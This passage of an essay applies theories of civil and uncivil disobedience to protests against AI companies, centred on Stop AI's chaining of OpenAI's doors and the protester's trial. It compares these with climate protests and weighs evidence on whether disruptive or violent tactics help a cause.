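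Some people disobey because the law orders them to do something their conscience forbids. A Northerner who refused to return a fugitive slave before the Civil War could not obey until the next election without doing wrong himself. Others, such as the Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters, disobey because the majority is treating a minority unjustly. Dworkin thought the missile protesters mostly disobeyed because they believed a policy was dangerously unwise for everyone, including the majority that supported it.

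Dworkin also separates persuasion from coercion. Protesters who use persuasion want the majority to listen and change its mind. Coercion is meant to make a policy so expensive or inconvenient that the government abandons it, whatever the majority thinks. Dworkin accepts coercion against a serious injustice as a last resort, if it is non-violent, has a reasonable prospect of success and will not backfire. A majority has no right to serve its own interests by oppressing others, so obstructing such a policy does not deny the majority anything it was entitled to.

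Dworkin leaves much less room for coercion against an unwise policy. Such a policy affects everyone's interests, and majority rule exists to settle disagreements about how to serve them. A minority that forces its view on the rest can justify this only by claiming to know better. It may still try to persuade the majority, but Dworkin doubted that occupying a military base did much to improve public debate about something as complicated as nuclear deterrence.

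AI protest could belong in any of these classes. Conscience is the least common ground for it, because hardly any laws require people to build or use AI. An official would be acting on this ground if she refused a direct order to certify a system she believed could kill thousands.

Some complaints about AI companies concern policy, such as that they are racing towards a disaster that would kill their own shareholders, while others concern justice, such as that they are risking the lives of people who have no say. Reichstadter made a complaint about justice on the ninth day of his hunger strike, telling Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that the companies had no right to endanger his family. Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn made both kinds of complaint, saying that AI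 might kill everyone and also blaming it for mass surveillance and for helping Israel to kill Palestinians in their homes.

If the real complaint is that nobody has authorised the risk, AI protest is about justice for now. For Americans, it would become a protest about policy if Congress examined the evidence and voted to accept the risk. An American who then chained herself to OpenAI's door would be trying to overrule a decision in which she had a fair say. A Kenyan's protest would still be about justice, because Kenyans have no say in what Congress decides.

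Coercion can offend against majority rule even when most people want AI to slow down. A poll does not authorise anyone to act for the majority, and wanting slower development is very different from wanting a permanent ban. Twenty people who lock a company's doors are acting on their own authority, even if many others sympathise.

### The blockade of OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. The company called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and other protesters refused. The police cited them and cut the chain.

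Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders, had announced through a bullhorn that they would try to prevent OpenAI from building its system. The protest was on a Saturday and KQED notes that the offices were closed, so it is very unlikely to have delayed OpenAI's work.

#### The necessity defence

Stop AI had already blocked OpenAI's entrances in the autumn of 2024, and it planned the same legal defence for those blockades. Its events page said that necessity meant its actions were justified "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". In California the defence requires more than that. A defendant must show, among other things, that she acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have thought her act necessary. Someone who breaks into a burning house to save a child would easily meet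 this test.

The blockade fits these requirements badly, because the protesters could have moved to the pavement and locking an empty office prevented nothing. The federal appeals court for the western United States is stricter. It held in 1991 that necessity can never excuse people who break a law that is not itself the target of their protest, although this ruling did not bind the state court that tried Kaufmyn.

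Her defence team tried to make Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testify about the danger. One member served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a judge quashed it in December 2025. The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. It is not clear whether the judge formally instructed them on necessity. Little can therefore be inferred from the verdict about what they thought of AI, since they could have believed Russell's testimony and still found no legal excuse for the chain.

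In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer says the judge dismissed the business interference charge because of free speech concerns. This probably explains why Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only three counts. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, required her to serve seven of them, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she entered jail on 14 August and is probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

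#### The moral question

A conviction does not settle whether the blockade was morally justified. Kaufmyn and her co-defendants readily admitted what they had done. A court that excused every sincere protester would also have to excuse those who blockade abortion clinics or vaccination centres. A court can therefore be right to convict someone who did nothing morally wrong.

Kaufmyn behaved much as Rawls thinks people should when they commit civil disobedience. She acted openly, hurt no one and said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. Later she said that she was not the one who should be in jail. The two statements are consistent, because someone can accept a penalty without thinking she deserves it.

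The blockade meets Rawls's other conditions less well. Its demand for a permanent ban rested on a disputed forecast, and campaigners were about to win their first important law. The protesters could have delivered the same message legally from a few feet away. But the blockade did very little harm. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety. That seems a serious accusation for locking a closed office, although chaining a door can be dangerous if anyone is inside. On Rawls's view, the blockade was probably unjustified, but only mildly.

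The protesters' legal and moral defences also conflicted. A necessity defence is strongest when the act physically prevents a harm, while Rawls's defence is strongest when the act is a form of speech that leaves the decision to others. A symbolic chain on a Saturday makes sense as speech but prevents almost nothing. If the group had stopped OpenAI's work for a month, it would have had a stronger necessity defence but a much weaker claim to be only addressing the public.

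Since the trial, Stop AI has begun directing its protests at San Francisco's City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies". The city cannot license frontier AI, but an elected body is a better target than a company's office for the complaint that AI companies lack authorisation.

### Comparison with climate protest

Climate activists have already faced many of these arguments. In October 2023 two young men sprayed orange paint over the Radcliffe Camera, an eighteenth-century library in Oxford, to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Just Stop Oil (2026), the campaign they supported, reports that the judge would not let them argue that the protest was proportionate or that they believed the owners would have consented. In September 2026 they received suspended sentences.

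In an earlier case, in 2008, a British jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists over damage to the chimney of a coal power station at Kingsnorth in Kent. The court let them argue that they had acted to protect other people's property from climate change, and the climate scientist James Hansen gave evidence for them, much as Russell did for Kaufmyn. The two courts allowed very different arguments, though the moral case for painting the chimney was not hugely different from the case for painting the library.

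#### The democratic objection

Critics say that people who disrupt daily life to change a policy are claiming more influence than their fellow citizens, who vote and obey the law. Climate activists reply that elections give no voice to people abroad, such as Bangladeshis, or to people not yet born, who will suffer most from warming, and that oil companies already buy more than their share of influence. AI protesters can similarly argue that elections give no voice to people abroad, such as Kenyans, or to children, and that lobbyists already have more than their share of influence.

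This reply shows that the existing decision is unfair, but not that the protesters should make it instead, since Bangladeshis did not elect Just Stop Oil to represent them. The reply is strongest when protesters ask for a fairer procedure. Extinction Rebellion, another British climate group, demanded a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people would hear evidence and recommend policy. AI protesters could ask for one too, and people who think the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to fear an assembly.

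#### Who pays for disruption

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil supporters climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. One defence of such tactics is that the drivers have helped to cause climate change and have not done their fair share to stop it. If a delay burdens them no more than doing their share would have, they have no strong complaint.

The argument is clever, but it fails for drivers who have already done their share, because a roadblock delays them along with everyone else. It also applies badly to AI. In the imaginary constituency of 60,000 adults, each person's fair share of the campaign for a licensing law was 12 minutes a year. A two-hour traffic jam would take ten years' worth from every driver at once, and would not by itself persuade any legislator. Blocking an AI company's door is fairer because the burden falls mainly on people who create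 the risk, although it also falls on the police and the cleaners.

#### Existential risk in climate justice

In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (2024), Alex McLaughlin asks why philosophers of climate justice seldom discuss the possibility that warming will end humanity, when activists mention it constantly. He answers that the philosophers' theories mostly describe how governments should divide the work of cutting emissions if all of them cooperate, in which case warming never becomes so dangerous. He thinks existential risk deserves more attention once philosophers ask what to do when powerful governments keep failing.

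Unlike the climate debate, the debate about AI began with extinction and only later turned to who owes what to whom. McLaughlin's point supports taking the worst outcomes seriously when governments fail, which could justify protests that place greater burdens on other people. But climate activists can rely on broad scientific agreement that emissions are warming the planet and already doing harm. AI protesters have no comparable agreement about extinction, so they should be more cautious about burdening others, even though the possible harm is greater.

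### Uncivil disobedience and violence

Delmas thinks the usual grounds for obeying the law can also require resistance. She objects that philosophers have admired civil disobedience so much that they neglect every other kind. People who hid fugitive slaves acted in secret because acting openly would have led to the slaves being sent back. British suffragettes smashed windows and set fire to empty buildings. Delmas calls such acts uncivil and defends some of them, rather than stretching the word "civil" to cover them. She argues that the reasons for civil disobedience can sometimes justify uncivil disobedience, even in a fairly decent democracy. Civility expresses respect between citizens who treat one another as equals, and rude or disruptive protest can show that a society does not treat everyone as an equal. She still expects resisters to respect other people's basic interests and to do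 no more harm than necessary.

We can test uncivil acts against AI by asking whether they are necessary, likely to succeed, and do harm proportionate to the good. Suppose an engineer has test results showing that her company has hidden a grave danger. Her managers have ignored her and the law does not protect her, so she secretly copies the results and sends them anonymously to a regulator. Her act passes all three tests because she may have no better option, the regulator can act on what it learns, and the company loses some privacy to which it had little right.

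Sabotaging a data centre would probably fail all of them. Campaigners still have lawful options, the same building may store a hospital's records, and the developer could soon move its work elsewhere. The attack would also give the developer a good reason to become more secretive, which would make public supervision harder.

Violence against people is much worse, and it has already happened. In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home. An hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026), he had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. Months earlier, Stop AI had announced that Kirchner, who had by then left the group, had assaulted a fellow member, and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI companies' employees.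 Stop AI was right to make that fear public, even if doing so hurt the campaign.

Extinction would be so bad that almost any act that might prevent it can seem proportionate. Suppose one man believes that an attack would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, and so save 8,000 lives on average. Another believes that AI will save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that attacking a regulator would bring this forward by three days, saving about 8,200 lives. Neither can measure the numbers he relies on, and each is sure that the other is a fanatic. A principle that permitted violence on the basis of such estimates would permit both attacks.

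Neither man even knows whether his attack would help. Another executive, perhaps a less careful one, would take over, and governments might treat peaceful campaigners as a security threat. But the victim would certainly be hurt. A bystander who uses force to stop a murder can see the attack and knows what will happen if he waits, but no one is in that position with AI.

Uncertainty about the risk from AI matters much less for lawful protest than for killing a researcher, which can't be undone if the forecast behind it was mistaken. If the risk turns out to be negligible, people who marched against it will have wasted some time and perhaps delayed a useful product, but they can admit their mistake and stop.

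### Whether disruption helps a cause

Reichstadter had protested about other causes before he turned to AI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that in June 2022, after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington and said in a video from there that "Civil resistance works".

The best-known evidence for this is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the mainly non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But these were campaigns to bring down governments, expel occupiers or win independence, and the successful ones often had enormous numbers of supporters. The comparison is good evidence against violence, but much weaker evidence about whether a small group in a democracy gains anything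 by breaking the law.

Experiments address that question more directly. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about protests ranging from peaceful marches to blocked highways and vandalism. The protesters included animal rights activists and opponents of Donald Trump. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, mainly because they identified with the protesters less. In five, they also became less favourable to the cause itself.

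A radical group may nevertheless help its more moderate allies. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 people in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, rather than radical demands. These tactics made the moderate group look more reasonable by comparison.

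Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Other news that month could have contributed to this small rise in support.

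Election results measure behaviour instead of stated opinions. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Like Madestam, he used rainfall to estimate the effect of protests, in this case the violent ones in April 1968 after the murder of Martin Luther King. These violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, which may have decided that year's election. Many of the non-violent protests were illegal, so Wasow's findings are evidence against violence more than against lawbreaking.

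No published experiment seems to have tested protests against AI risk, and the results for other causes may not apply. Most Americans already want AI to slow down but seldom base their votes on the issue, so AI campaigners may need to attract attention more than to change minds. A blockade can attract attention, but it could also make a common worry look like a fringe concern. In that case, moderate groups would benefit only if the public could tell them apart from the blockaders.

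Kaufmyn's punishment attracted more notice than her protests had. When she held a press conference on the day her trial was due to begin, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's emailed press release. After she went to jail, journalists in Britain, Israel and elsewhere wrote about her. Nobody has measured whether their readers became more willing to support a law on AI. Researchers could find out quite cheaply by showing some people a report of her blockade and others a report of the October rallies, then asking both groups whether the government should license frontier AI.
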